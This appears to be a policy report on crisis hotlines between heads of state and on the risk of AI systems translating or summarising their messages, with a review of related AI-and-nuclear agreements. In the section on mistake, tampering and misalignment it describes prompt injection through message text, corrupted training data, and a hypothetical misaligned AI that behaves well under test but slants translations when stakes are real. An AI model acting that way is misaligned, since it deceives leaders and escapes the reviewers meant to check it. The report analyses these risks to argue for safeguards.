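# Keeping leader-to-leader crisis messages in full text, translated by people and free of AI intermediaries

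## How leaders' crisis messages travel, and where AI could come between them

A leader crisis channel is a standing link between two governments for urgent messages between their heads of state or government. The best known connects Washington and Moscow and is usually called the hotline. These channels exist for moments when a leader may be about to act on a false belief, for example because a radar shows missiles that are not there, a test rocket strays over a border, or a fleet's course looks like the start of an attack. A direct message from the other side can correct the belief if it arrives in time and the recipient understands what the sender meant.

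The two leaders often share no language, so someone has to translate, and someone usually advises the recipient on what the message implies. AI systems can now do much of this work faster than people. An AI intermediary is an AI system that translates, summarises, interprets, filters or drafts messages between the leaders. The term excludes machinery that leaves the wording alone, such as a cipher machine or a program that picks a satellite circuit. An intermediary that is faulty, or misaligned (pursuing aims its builders did not intend), could change what a leader believes about an attack. One safeguard would be a full-text rule, under which the leader must receive the whole message with the original attached, not just a summary. A stricter version would also require human translators.

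### Why the 1963 link carried text

Diplomats had discussed a direct link between Washington and Moscow since the 1950s, but it took the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 to get one built. According to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), the crisis exposed a glaring deficiency in the two governments' ability to communicate effectively in moments of great danger. *Washington-Moscow Hotline*, Crypto Museum's online history of the link and its cipher machines, reports that the Americans needed about twelve hours to receive, decode and translate one letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

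American and Soviet negotiators signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* that created the link in Geneva on 20 June 1963. Its body is a few sentences long. Each government agreed to keep the link working continuously on its own territory and to deliver promptly to its head of government anything the other head of government sent over it. *Close Calls* (Taylor and Bean, 2022), a study of hotlines as a communication technology, points out that neither government promised to use the link. Neither government accepted any rule about who should translate the messages or how.

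Under an annex on equipment, Moscow would send in Russian and Washington in English. Each side therefore gave the other four sets of teleprinters (machines that type out text arriving over a telegraph line), with Cyrillic machines going to Washington and Latin ones to Moscow. The recipient translated the messages. This practice, receiving-end translation, lets the sender control the exact words and the recipient rely on translators it has chosen. The recipient also has the original text, so anyone who doubts the translation can check it. A press caption of August 1963, which Crypto Museum reproduces, described the use of both languages as a protection against translation errors.

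According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, a reference list of hotlines, the leaders used written messages mainly because telephone calls would have made them depend too much on rapid translation, whereas text gave them time to read carefully before they answered. Crypto Museum adds that in the 1960s neither side could easily encrypt speech on a shared line without revealing secret technology to the other.

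The red telephone on the president's desk is a persistent myth. The Jimmy Carter Library in Atlanta displays a red phone with a placard that wrongly identifies it as the one the Carter White House used for the Moscow hotline. The first hotline carried no voice, and its main American terminal was in the Pentagon. The White House had no terminal until the first Soviet message arrived in June 1967, when the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had the line quickly patched through from the Pentagon.

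The link has since moved from teleprinters to fax in the 1980s and to secure e-mail in 2008, with a chat function for its operators, but it has remained a channel for written messages. The two presidents can also talk over a separate Direct Voice Link, which has carried video in recent years. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin used it for a video call in December 2021. The presidents also make ordinary telephone calls. Putin and Donald Trump spoke by telephone on 9 October 2026, according to *Песков* (2026), a report in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета.

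### One message, stage by stage

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* gives an unusually detailed public account of how a hotline message moves. It was written in 1977 as a secret paper for the president's national security adviser, and the government declassified it in full in 2013. The equipment it describes is long gone, but any written message between leaders still has to go through roughly the same steps, and an AI system could take over or assist at most of them. The paper predates such systems, so what one might do at each step is inferred.

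Someone first has to draft the message. An AI system could turn a president's spoken points into finished prose, or offer versions in different tones. It might mistakenly make a threat firmer than the president intended, or add an assurance that nobody meant to give. Leaders can catch mistakes most easily at this stage, because the draft is in their own language. Manipulation could be subtler, because a system that handles both languages well could choose an English phrase that looks mild in Washington but becomes harsh when translated into Russian. A president who reads no Russian would have no reason to object.

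Every outgoing message then needed the president's approval, given either directly or through the secretary of state, the secretary of defense or the national security adviser. The danger at this step is that the president could approve a message based on an AI summary on an aide's screen, without seeing the full text.

The White House sent the approved text to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon by secure fax, teletype or telephone, or by courier. Before releasing it, the center's deputy director for operations had to call the White House Situation Room to confirm that the text was authentic and that the president had approved it. An AI system could usefully compare the two copies word by word, but if it missed a change, an altered text would pass as a match. An attacker might also use a synthetic voice on the call to confirm a forged message. Even without AI, the call confirms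 only where the text came from and who approved it, so it would not catch a mistake that the president had also overlooked.

The operators then transmitted the message. The Department of Defense estimated that a message of two or three sentences could leave for Moscow within five minutes of approval, over one of two cable routes or, if necessary, by satellite. The link encrypted the text between terminals, but encryption gives no protection against an AI intermediary, which handles the message before encryption or after decryption, when the text is plain. During transmission itself, such a system could do little except sort and prioritise traffic. Because operators test the link daily, they might want a filter to separate test messages from real ones, but a filter that mistook a real message for a test would delay it.

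The Department of Defense described the procedure for getting a message from the Moscow terminal to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, as "unknown", adding only that experience suggested it was extremely rapid. Neither government would have been able to see an AI intermediary at the other's end.

When a message came the other way, the deputy director for operations alerted the senior watch officer in the Situation Room immediately, before anyone had translated it. At this point an AI system could rate the message's urgency or produce a gist, a quick partial translation sent up before the full one. If the gist read "Moscow threatens retaliation" but the full translation, minutes later, contained a conditional warning and an offer to talk, the president's advisers would have spent those minutes discussing retaliation.

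Translators at the Pentagon center then put the Russian into English, which in the department's experience took around ten minutes for an official message, and a copy went to the Situation Room. An AI system could do the whole translation, draft one for a person to correct, or check a person's version. The obvious errors are a dropped "not", a wrong number, or "will" in place of "may". Tone is harder to get right and can matter as much. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to send Lyndon Johnson what Taylor and Bean call a veiled threat, and Johnson responded by sending more naval forces to the region. Kosygin went no further. A translation that made the threat explicit would have presented Johnson with an ultimatum, and one that softened it might have read as a complaint. No one knows how he would have responded to either.

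Taylor and Bean cite the historians Simon and Simon, who found that Moscow used the link that week to obscure its intentions and gain time as well as to inform. An AI system trained to produce clear, helpful English might remove ambiguity that the sender intended.

The 1977 paper does not make clear whether the Russian original went to the White House with the English translation. For Kosygin's first message of 1967, at least, both versions survive in the declassified record. A full-text rule would require sending both the original and the translation.

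The 1977 account stops at the Situation Room, but the message still has to reach the president, and advisers have to say what they think it means. Taylor and Bean observe that planners of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3, the people and systems that warn of attack, inform the leader and carry orders) tend to describe the information that goes in and the decision that comes out, but not the discussion and argument in between. At this stage, an AI system could put a summary on top of the translation, compare the message with everything the same leader has written before, or estimate the chance that the sender is bluffing. Mistakes here are the hardest to find. Someone can catch a translator's error by going back to the Russian, but there is no original against which to check an estimate that a message is "probably deceptive". A summary can also mislead while every sentence in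 it is accurate, by opening with the threat and leaving out the offer.

The reply then goes through the same steps in the other direction. The two sides exchanged about twenty messages in the 1967 crisis. If one leader had misread the third message, the fourth would have seemed odd to the other leader, and a leader who already suspects a trick may take an odd reply as proof of one.

Pre-agreed messages avoid most of these steps. Under a protocol that the two governments signed in 1976, each side stored the full texts of six standard notices and could send any of them as a code word and a number. For instance, "ATOM 222" meant that the sender's missile warning systems had detected unidentified objects and that the sender wanted urgent clarification. Such a message needs no translation during a crisis, because both governments agreed on the English and Russian texts beforehand, so it leaves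 an AI intermediary almost nothing to do. But the stored notices convey little information. Each ends with a promise of details, a request for an explanation, or both, and anything that follows must be sent as ordinary prose.

### Mistake, tampering and misalignment

Another of the six notices covers a failed launch that may carry the missile beyond the sender's territory. Its key phrase describes the missile as one "which is not carrying a nuclear weapon". If the same news arrived as ordinary Russian prose and the English version lost the "not", the president would see the same false sentence whatever caused the error. The cause still matters because different causes call for different defences.

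The error might be accidental. The system may have misparsed a long sentence or guessed at text that arrived garbled. Human translators make such mistakes too. The mistakes don't favour any country, and testing a system on many messages gives at least a rough idea of how often to expect them. A second competent reader with the Russian text will usually catch one. A second copy of the same AI model is a less reliable check because it may well misread the same sentence.

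An enemy could also tamper with the system, or with what it reads, so that it errs at a chosen moment and in a chosen direction. That enemy could be the other party to the crisis, a third state that would benefit from a war between the two, or an insider. The attack could come through corrupted training data, the software on the terminal, or the message itself, since a language model may treat a passage in the text it is translating as an instruction to follow. Measuring the error rate in peacetime gives no protection against this, because the attacker can keep the system accurate until the chosen moment. Secure equipment helps, as does having a person read the original on a machine the attacker has not reached. Proof that the message came from the Kremlin does not help if it is distorted afterwards in Washington.

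A misaligned AI could distort a leader's picture of the threat without any attacker, because training had given it an aim its builders did not intend and the distortion served that aim. This is hypothetical for crisis channels, where no public case exists, but the usual checks are poorly suited to catching it. The system could perform faultlessly on every test and distort only when the stakes were real. It would do better to choose the more hostile reading each time the Russian allows two fair ones than to drop a "not", which any Russian speaker would notice. A reviewer who compared the translation with the original line by line might approve every line and still pass on a message that sounds far more dangerous than the one the sender wrote. To catch this, the reviewer would need to read the whole text independently and ask whether the overall impression matched.

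### Which nuclear-armed states have such links

Other governments copied the Washington–Moscow arrangement, though seldom exactly. Taylor and Bean count thirteen further agreements between 1966 and 2018, involving twelve countries and NATO. Many of those lines connect defence ministries or military commands rather than national leaders. Most of the following information about pairs of nuclear-armed states comes from the Arms Control Association's list, last reviewed in May 2020.

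| Pair | Link between leaders | Other lines |
|---|---|---|
| United States–Russia | Written link since 1963; separate voice and video link | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange arms-control notifications below leader level |
| France–Russia | Direct link, agreed in 1966 | None listed |
| Britain–Russia | Direct link, agreed in 1967 | None listed |
| China–Russia | Hotline working since May 1998 | Defence ministries, since 2008 |
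| United States–China | Hotline agreed in April 1998, active since that June | Memorandum on military crisis communication under negotiation in November 2026 |
| China–India | Prime ministers' hotline, agreed in 2010 | Army hotline, agreed in 2018 |
| India–Pakistan | None listed; no link between nuclear command authorities | Telephone line between senior foreign-ministry officials; line between directors of military operations |

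India and Pakistan deserve particular attention because they have fought each other repeatedly, and in a nuclear crisis their leaders would have to rely on telephone and military lines or improvise.

Several separate arrangements between the United States and China have been in the news at once, and they are easy to confuse. The leaders' hotline dates from 1998. The Arms Control Association classes it as a head-of-state link, but nothing in its entry suggests a text system like the one between Washington and Moscow, with matched terminals and each side writing in its own language.

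After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. A working group of the two militaries met on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). In mid-November, Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026) cited a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the talks. Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their joint statement, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not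 mention hotlines or AI.

The September visit also produced an agreement to set up a channel for "AI incidents", or "SI incidents" in the White House version, since Trump prefers the term "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likened it in a headline to a nuclear hotline. The channel is for talking about AI accidents, and the published wording does not make it a line between the two presidents or cover whether AI may handle messages on other lines.

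### What is known about AI on these links today

No public source shows AI in use on the leader-to-leader crisis links. Crypto Museum's history of the Washington–Moscow link, from teleprinters to e-mail, doesn't mention AI, and neither does Taylor and Bean's account of the same equipment. A photograph from the link's fiftieth anniversary in August 2013 shows a senior presidential translator, an army or air force lieutenant colonel, standing behind the communicator at the terminal. The photograph is decent evidence that a person was translating in 2013, but poor evidence about practice in 2026. Even less is public about the Moscow end or the Chinese and Indian links. Governments keep these procedures secret, so AI could be in use without any public mention of it.

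AI might also be added to a crisis link without anyone proposing it. Taylor and Bean note that the Washington–Moscow link now uses commercial software for e-mail and chat, and makers of commercial office software have been adding AI translation and summaries to their products. A routine upgrade could give the link's operators a "summarise" button. It is not publicly known whether the link's managers accept such upgrades or remove those features first.

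## What the 2024 Biden–Xi affirmation covers and what it leaves out

No known agreement between nuclear-armed states governs whether AI may translate or summarise messages between their leaders. The nearest commitment is one Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House reported the whole commitment in one sentence of its readout (its published summary of the meeting): the two leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

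### The sentence and its status

In the readout, the sentence on nuclear weapons is in the middle of a short paragraph on AI. Before it, the leaders affirm the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety. After it, they stress the need to think carefully about the risks of military AI and to develop it prudently and responsibly. Only the nuclear sentence names a specific decision for people to control.

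Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, briefed reporters in Lima the same day. According to the White House transcript, he said that the United States and China had never made this statement before. When a reporter asked for more detail, Sullivan answered that you have to start with basic principles and build from there. He did not think anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, but he worried about the longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field.

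Another reporter said that China had refused in Seoul, weeks earlier, to sign a document on AI and nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan said only that the two sides had not reached this agreement at the leaders' November 2023 meeting in Woodside, California, but had now.

Sullivan used the word "agreed" and told reporters that the readout would present the point as an agreement, but in the readout the two leaders only affirm a need. Affirming a need means accepting that something ought to be so, which is weaker than promising to do it, although a government that later automated its launch decisions would plainly be going back on its word. The word "maintain" also made the sentence easy to accept, because it implies that both countries already had human control in 2024 and neither had to change anything.

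China's government issued its own account of the meeting, which made the same point about human control. The leaders signed no joint text, so each government can treat its own version as authoritative, and small differences between the languages could matter later. English uses "decision" for both the choice and the deliberation before it. Chinese has separate common words, *juédìng* for a decision and *juécè* for decision-making. A future text that used *juécè* would much more naturally cover the briefings and messages a leader relies on.

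The Lima affirmation is a political statement and creates no legal duty. Unlike the 1963 hotline memorandum, which was also brief, it gives the two governments no duties specific enough to break. It does not define "human control", specify who must exercise it or when, or give either government a way to check on the other.

The affirmation also did not bind the next president. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump would carry out the agreement, he replied, "No, obviously not." Sullivan said he hoped the incoming administration would build on it, but added that he was not predicting further steps and that China would make its own choice.

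### Whether it reaches messages between leaders

The Lima sentence does not mention communication, though the same readout covers it at some length. Both governments welcomed the return of high-level contacts between their armed forces, including between theatre commanders. The leaders also reiterated the importance of maintaining a "strategic channel of communication". The readout therefore covers AI, nuclear weapons and high-level channels, but it does not connect the three.

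Sullivan came a little closer to addressing crisis messages in his briefing. He described nuclear risk reduction as the full range of practices for avoiding mistake and miscalculation. A leader crisis channel is one such practice, but he was explaining how risk reduction differs from arms control, and he did not mention hotlines or translation.

The sentence can cover messages only through the words "human control". On a narrow reading, these words require only that a person gives the order to launch. A broader reading also requires that a machine does not control the information that person uses to decide.

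The wording favours the narrow reading because it puts "the decision to use nuclear weapons" under human control, and Sullivan's remark about handing over control of the weapons supports that reading too. The best evidence is that the Americans already had a longer formula and did not use it at Lima. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States used nearly the same words in a joint working paper for that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

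The word "informing" matters in that formula because translating an adversary's message during a missile alert directly informs the decision. The Lima sentence omits the word. The Chinese side may have refused it, or nobody may have proposed it; Sullivan did not describe the drafting. The State Department had earlier included the formula in the first version of its declaration on responsible military use of AI, in February 2023, but dropped it from the version that other governments endorsed that November.

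The broad reading is still plausible. Being in control usually means more than being the one who acts. A pilot whose altimeter has been tampered with still operates the controls, but we wouldn't say the pilot controls the plane's altitude. If the purpose at Lima was to stop machines from starting a nuclear war, it would be strange to forbid a machine to give the order but let it determine what the person giving the order believes.

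Taken literally, however, the broad reading rules out too much. For decades, leaders have learned about missile launches from satellites, radars and the computers that process their signals. A workable version would have to distinguish machines that measure or transmit from machines that choose what the leader is told. This is fairly easy for written messages, because a competent person can compare the original with what the leader received and make the final judgment about what it meant. It is harder for missile warnings, where the closest equivalent to an original is a mass of sensor data that few people could interpret in the time available.

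Even the 2022 formula would not amount to a full-text rule. It calls for human control and involvement, and an official could be involved in some sense while only skimming an AI system's English version and never seeing the Russian original.

### How a leader could keep control and still be misled

Suppose there is a crisis over Taiwan, and the American president sees satellite pictures of several empty Chinese missile garages. Xi writes that the missile brigades have been out on an exercise and will *guīwèi*, or return to their proper place, before dawn. An AI system translates the word as "be in position" and puts the line at the top of a summary: "Missile brigades will be in position before dawn." The Chinese text stays on a server, and nobody in the room can read Chinese.

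The president asks for military options, listens to an objection from the secretary of state, spends ten minutes alone and then orders a nuclear strike on the brigades. An officer confirms the president's identity using the proper codes. Human crews carry out the order.

Xi had announced a withdrawal, but the president believed he had announced a deployment, and only a machine had handled the words that would have shown the difference. An audit of the formal controls alone would still find nothing wrong. The president had sole authority to give the order, took advice from people, could have refused, and knew what the order meant. No AI system chose a target or had access to a launch circuit. On the narrow reading, the United States kept to the Lima affirmation throughout.

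A tired human translator might make the same mistake. The narrow reading would be satisfied then too, because it doesn't cover how a leader came to believe something.

Even on the broad reading, the Lima sentence also does not cover a president's order to launch a conventional strike, put bombers on alert or send submarines to sea, since none of these is a decision to use nuclear weapons. A misread message might well lead to one of these smaller steps first. China would then see American bombers dispersing in response to a message it had meant as reassurance, and might react to that.

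### What Russia, Britain, France and the United Nations have said

Britain has made a national pledge as well as the joint one. In its 2022 policy on military AI, the Ministry of Defence promised to maintain "human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. "Political" means that elected leaders, not just any officer, must be in control. The phrase does not specify what those leaders must be shown. France's clearest statement is the joint working paper, which includes the word "informing".

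When Biden and Xi met in Lima, Russia had made no comparable public pledge about AI. Its nuclear doctrine, which Putin revised three days later, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. That supports human control on the narrow reading, though the rule is much older than the concern about AI. The doctrine also allows the president to tell other countries' leaders that Russia is ready to use nuclear weapons or has decided to do so. The difference between "ready to" and "decided to" is critical in such messages, but the doctrine has no provision on how to translate them.

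In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It supports human control and oversight of those systems, not just of the final decision, so it comes closer than the Lima sentence to addressing how messages are handled. But such resolutions do not bind governments, and the United States and Russia were among the few states that voted against this one.

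### The Washington summit of September 2026

The Trump administration took up AI with China again, at first without mentioning nuclear weapons. Days before Xi's state visit to Washington, American and Chinese teams discussed AI during their trade and economic consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). American officials announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. The leaders' talks ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group.

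Each government then published its own list of results, and the two lists show how quickly parallel texts diverge. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both. Both announce a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits alongside the incident channel, but the American version puts the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese version "in November 2026". The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), yet the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The difference in terms probably doesn't matter, since everyone involved knows which technology is meant. But officials had time to compare these texts before publishing them, and a translator in a crisis would not have that time.

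Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the administration on these talks, said at a New York gala on 10 November that they would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He wanted either side to be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving one of its models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The talks had not yet begun at that point, two days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, and there was apparently no public report of a first session by early December.

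The planned memorandum between the two armed forces is more relevant to crisis messages. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two sides agreed in September to sign it "as soon as possible". ABC News described the Chinese government's one-page summary of the visit as light on detail, and the public accounts do not show whether the memorandum will cover translation or AI. Церковный reported in mid-November that negotiators were trying to agree on it before the Shenzhen summit. No report of a signing had appeared by early December, so they seem to have missed that target. The unsigned memorandum could still include a rule about translation, though it would bind military officers and not necessarily the staff who handle messages between presidents.

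### The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026

Trump and Xi held a bilateral meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI, which he counted among the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne carried Reuters' report of the interview as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

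Bessent's descriptions of the understanding do not quite match. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and then that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Read literally, the first version covers every military decision, but it presupposes that AI will be making such decisions, with people somehow involved. The later versions cover only major operations, and Bessent did not say what makes an operation major.

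The understanding is wider than the Lima sentence because it covers conventional operations, so it would apply if the president in the Taiwan example ordered a non-nuclear strike. But its wording is weaker, because Bessent spoke of people being "involved", while Biden and Xi had spoken of "control". Someone who confirms a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision, but whether they control it depends on what they know and whether they could realistically refuse.

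| Statement | Decisions covered | Role of people | Does it cover the leader's information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Starting or ending nuclear use | "In the loop" | Yes, through "informing" |
| Britain, France and US, 2022 | Nuclear use | Control and involvement | Yes, through "informing" |
| Biden and Xi, Lima, 2024 | Nuclear use | Control | Only on a broad reading |
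| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, 2026, as Bessent described it | Major military operations; in one version, any military decision | Involvement | Not in Bessent's account |

Most of what is publicly known about the understanding comes from that one interview, which was with a treasury secretary, not a defence official. Bessent's phrase "when it says" might mean that a written text exists, but it might equally be loose speech. Reuters mentioned "other safeguards" alongside human involvement but didn't list them. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

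Putin was in Shenzhen too, so the three leaders could easily have brought Russia into the Lima commitment, but they left AI out of their joint declaration. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*), as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed in 1985, but set no date for the promised dialogue on nuclear risks. Putin himself said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force any country to comply (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

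Statements like these still have value. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks with the United States on the ground that its arsenal is much smaller, so getting Xi to agree to any sentence about nuclear decisions was an achievement. A shared principle also gives later negotiators something to cite. If an American official proposed in 2027 that people should translate crisis messages, a Chinese counterpart could hardly object to the general aim, and the two could move on to whether human control includes translation. Someone would still have to argue that it does, because that question was not settled in Lima or Shenzhen.

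### From a principle to something people can apply

Many of those who want to go further than the 2024 affirmation use the phrase "meaningful human control". Campaigners in the debate about autonomous weapons adopted it in the early 2010s because they feared that governments would call a weapon controlled whenever a person had pressed a button at some point. "Meaningful" was meant to exclude cases where an operator approves a target without understanding why the machine chose it. Governments have discussed the phrase in Geneva for years without agreeing on a definition.

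For nuclear weapons, Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also says that agreements between states must turn the broad political principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. For messages between leaders, that means replacing "human control" with instructions that a duty officer could follow or break. Someone who reads the sender's language must read the original, and if the leader acts on an AI version before then, the leader must know that nobody has checked it yet.

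The Taiwan example is a fair test for any proposed definition of meaningful control. One definition might call control meaningful whenever an authorised person has advice, time and the power to refuse. The president had all three and still misunderstood Xi, so that definition does not catch the error. A stricter definition would also require that someone who reads Chinese has compared the original with what the president was shown. The White House would have failed that requirement before the president asked for any options, and an official could have pointed this out while there was still time to find a translator.

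## The case for and against human translation and full text

If the White House had passed the stricter test in the Taiwan example, it would already have been following most of a full-text rule. No published proposal appears to contain the whole rule, but its parts are spread across papers on other subjects, mostly nuclear command systems and hotline hardware.

The rule can also be more or less strict. A human-only rule keeps AI away from the message. A human-first rule has a person translate and then lets an AI system check the result, while a machine-first rule has the AI translate and a person review. Under all three, the leader gets the full text with the original attached. Much of the disagreement is about whether the person or the AI should translate first, and less of it is about whether AI should be used at all.

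### Proposals that contain part of the rule

Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, came nearest to proposing a ban. After workshops with experts from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, Saltini recommended that those five governments quickly agree a moratorium on putting high-risk AI models into NC3. Saltini singled out large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots and many new translation tools) as an exceptional risk to crisis stability because they are opaque and unreliable. The objection about reliability is weaker now that models make far fewer mistakes than in 2023, but the one about opacity still stands because nobody can reliably trace why a model chose one word over another.

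A moratorium on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) might not cover a hotline. According to Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, NC3 is one of three parts of a larger American system for national leaders. The other two are communications for the president and senior leaders, and keeping the government running in an emergency. An official who wanted an AI translator on the Moscow link could truthfully say that the moratorium did not apply to it. To close this gap, a ban would have to mention leaders' channels by name.

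Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, warned in a study of nuclear miscommunication that relying too heavily on machine translation could cause substantial misinterpretation unless governments also invest in people with fluent language skills and cultural understanding. This is a reason to hire linguists, but not to ban machine translation.

Other proposals would label AI's work without excluding it. In July 2026 Nobel laureates and others meeting in Rome called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. The European Leadership Network's commentary on their declaration, *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), argues that decision-makers must at least know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the time and authority to disregard it. For a crisis message, this would mean labelling the AI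 translation. A president who can't read Russian would know from the label to be careful, but would still need a person who can read the original.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which came out of a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, suggests firebreaks to keep a tool brought in for a support task from drifting into more sensitive work without new testing and authorisation. Such a firebreak would stop a routine upgrade from giving hotline operators a "summarise" button.

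Hotline designers have mostly worried about things other than AI intermediaries. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) describes CATALINK, a proposed crisis link with as few components as possible, which would leave little room for a language model. Steins (2025), in *Securing the Signal*, recommended biometric checks on senders and preset codes for messages such as "No launch detected". Steins was concerned about outsiders using AI to fake a leader's voice or face, not about the recipient's own staff using AI to translate.

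Someone drafting the rule could borrow the ban from Saltini and the firebreak from the roundtable. But none of these proposals requires the leader to receive the original text along with the translation. The closest precedent for that is the hotline, which has sent each message in the sender's language since 1963.

### Why these messages might deserve special treatment

Leaders send very few crisis messages. Washington and Moscow exchanged about twenty during the 1967 war, which was a busy week for the hotline. Machine translation is most useful when there is more text than people can read, as with intercepted phone calls or foreign news, and a leader crisis channel never has that problem. Having people translate twenty messages adds minutes of delay but otherwise requires very little of a government. Whether it can spare those minutes is a serious, separate question.

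That small drawback has to be weighed against the chance of a nuclear strike ordered by mistake. In ordinary diplomacy, an embassy that misreads a letter can telephone the next morning to clear it up. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window for confirming an incoming strike and choosing a response at 15 to 30 minutes, and at under ten for newer missiles that manoeuvre around sensors. It adds that leaders under such pressure tend to fix on the first ideas raised. A correction that arrives eight minutes after an inaccurate summary may therefore come too late, even if nobody has yet given an order.

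One panellist at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable argued that the slowness of human diplomatic channels is useful because it holds escalation back. On a hotline, a slow reply can calm a crisis, but a president who doesn't yet know what the other side has said gains nothing from waiting and may guess at the message.

AI translation also creates a risk that many people will make the same mistake. If the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House all use one model, they could all read the same wrong sentence and treat their agreement as confirmation. Using different products may not help much. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples in 109 languages that most leading translation systems get wrong. One is an English sentence about two nurses who share the men's 100-metre world record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and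 GPT-5.6 Sol all translated the nurses as women in Czech, even though the sentence included the word "men's". The collection shows that rival systems can fail in the same way, but not how often they do, because contributors could submit an example only if at least eight of ten machine translations failed on it.

Rival systems can also share political assumptions. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models from American, Chinese and French companies to translate recipes for "the enemy", "the aggressor", "the coloniser" or "the neighbour", without naming a language. Across 15,680 responses, the models often picked a language instead of asking which one the user meant. All eight picked Russian when the request came in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian or Azerbaijani. Russian was also the most common choice overall apart from English, even for the Chinese models.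 This may only reflect what people write on the internet, and recipes are very different from ultimatums. But a government that bought a second model from a different country as a safeguard could find that both models make the same assumption.

Two copies of an AI model can let more translation mistakes through than two people, even if the model is more accurate than a human translator, because the copies can make the same mistakes. As an invented example, suppose a human translator makes a meaning-changing mistake in one message in 50, and a second person catches nine out of ten of those. One message in 500 then reaches the leader wrong. Now suppose an AI model makes such a mistake in only one message in 250, but a second copy of the model repeats it eight times out of ten. About one message in 310 then reaches the leader wrong. If a person who catches nine mistakes in ten checks the model's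 work instead, the figure falls to one in 2,500.

Combining people and machines works best on those numbers, which counts against the human-only version. But the calculation only applies to accidental errors, because a reviewer's usual success rate is almost no guide to how well they would catch tampering or misalignment.

Finally, a second linguist can check a translation against the written original, which also helps people work out why a message looks strange. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* describes a nuclear crisis exercise in which players became less and less able to tell deliberate deception from technical failure as their communications broke down. With an AI intermediary, they would also have had to consider whether their own software had distorted a sensible message from the other side, a possibility that anyone with the original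 could rule out.

All of this assumes that hotlines are worth protecting. According to *Call Me Maybe: Hotlines and Global Catastrophic Risk*, there is little empirical evidence that they work, and nobody has tested one in limiting or ending a nuclear war. Even clearly worded messages can be misunderstood. Steins recounts how Russia used a military line in Syria to warn American forces to leave a position before an attack. The Americans replied that they were staying. The Russians attacked anyway and suffered dozens of casualties. A perfect translation would not have helped, because the Russians misjudged whether the Americans meant what they said.

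### What tests of AI translation and rewriting have found

There appears to be no public test of how well current frontier models translate diplomatic messages, including hotline messages. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary text, where human translators no longer outperform the models.

Each year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has expert annotators mark the errors in competing systems' translations and in a human translation of the same text. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reviewed three years of these results. Until 2023 the human translation usually came first, but in 2024 it came first in none of the three language pairs.

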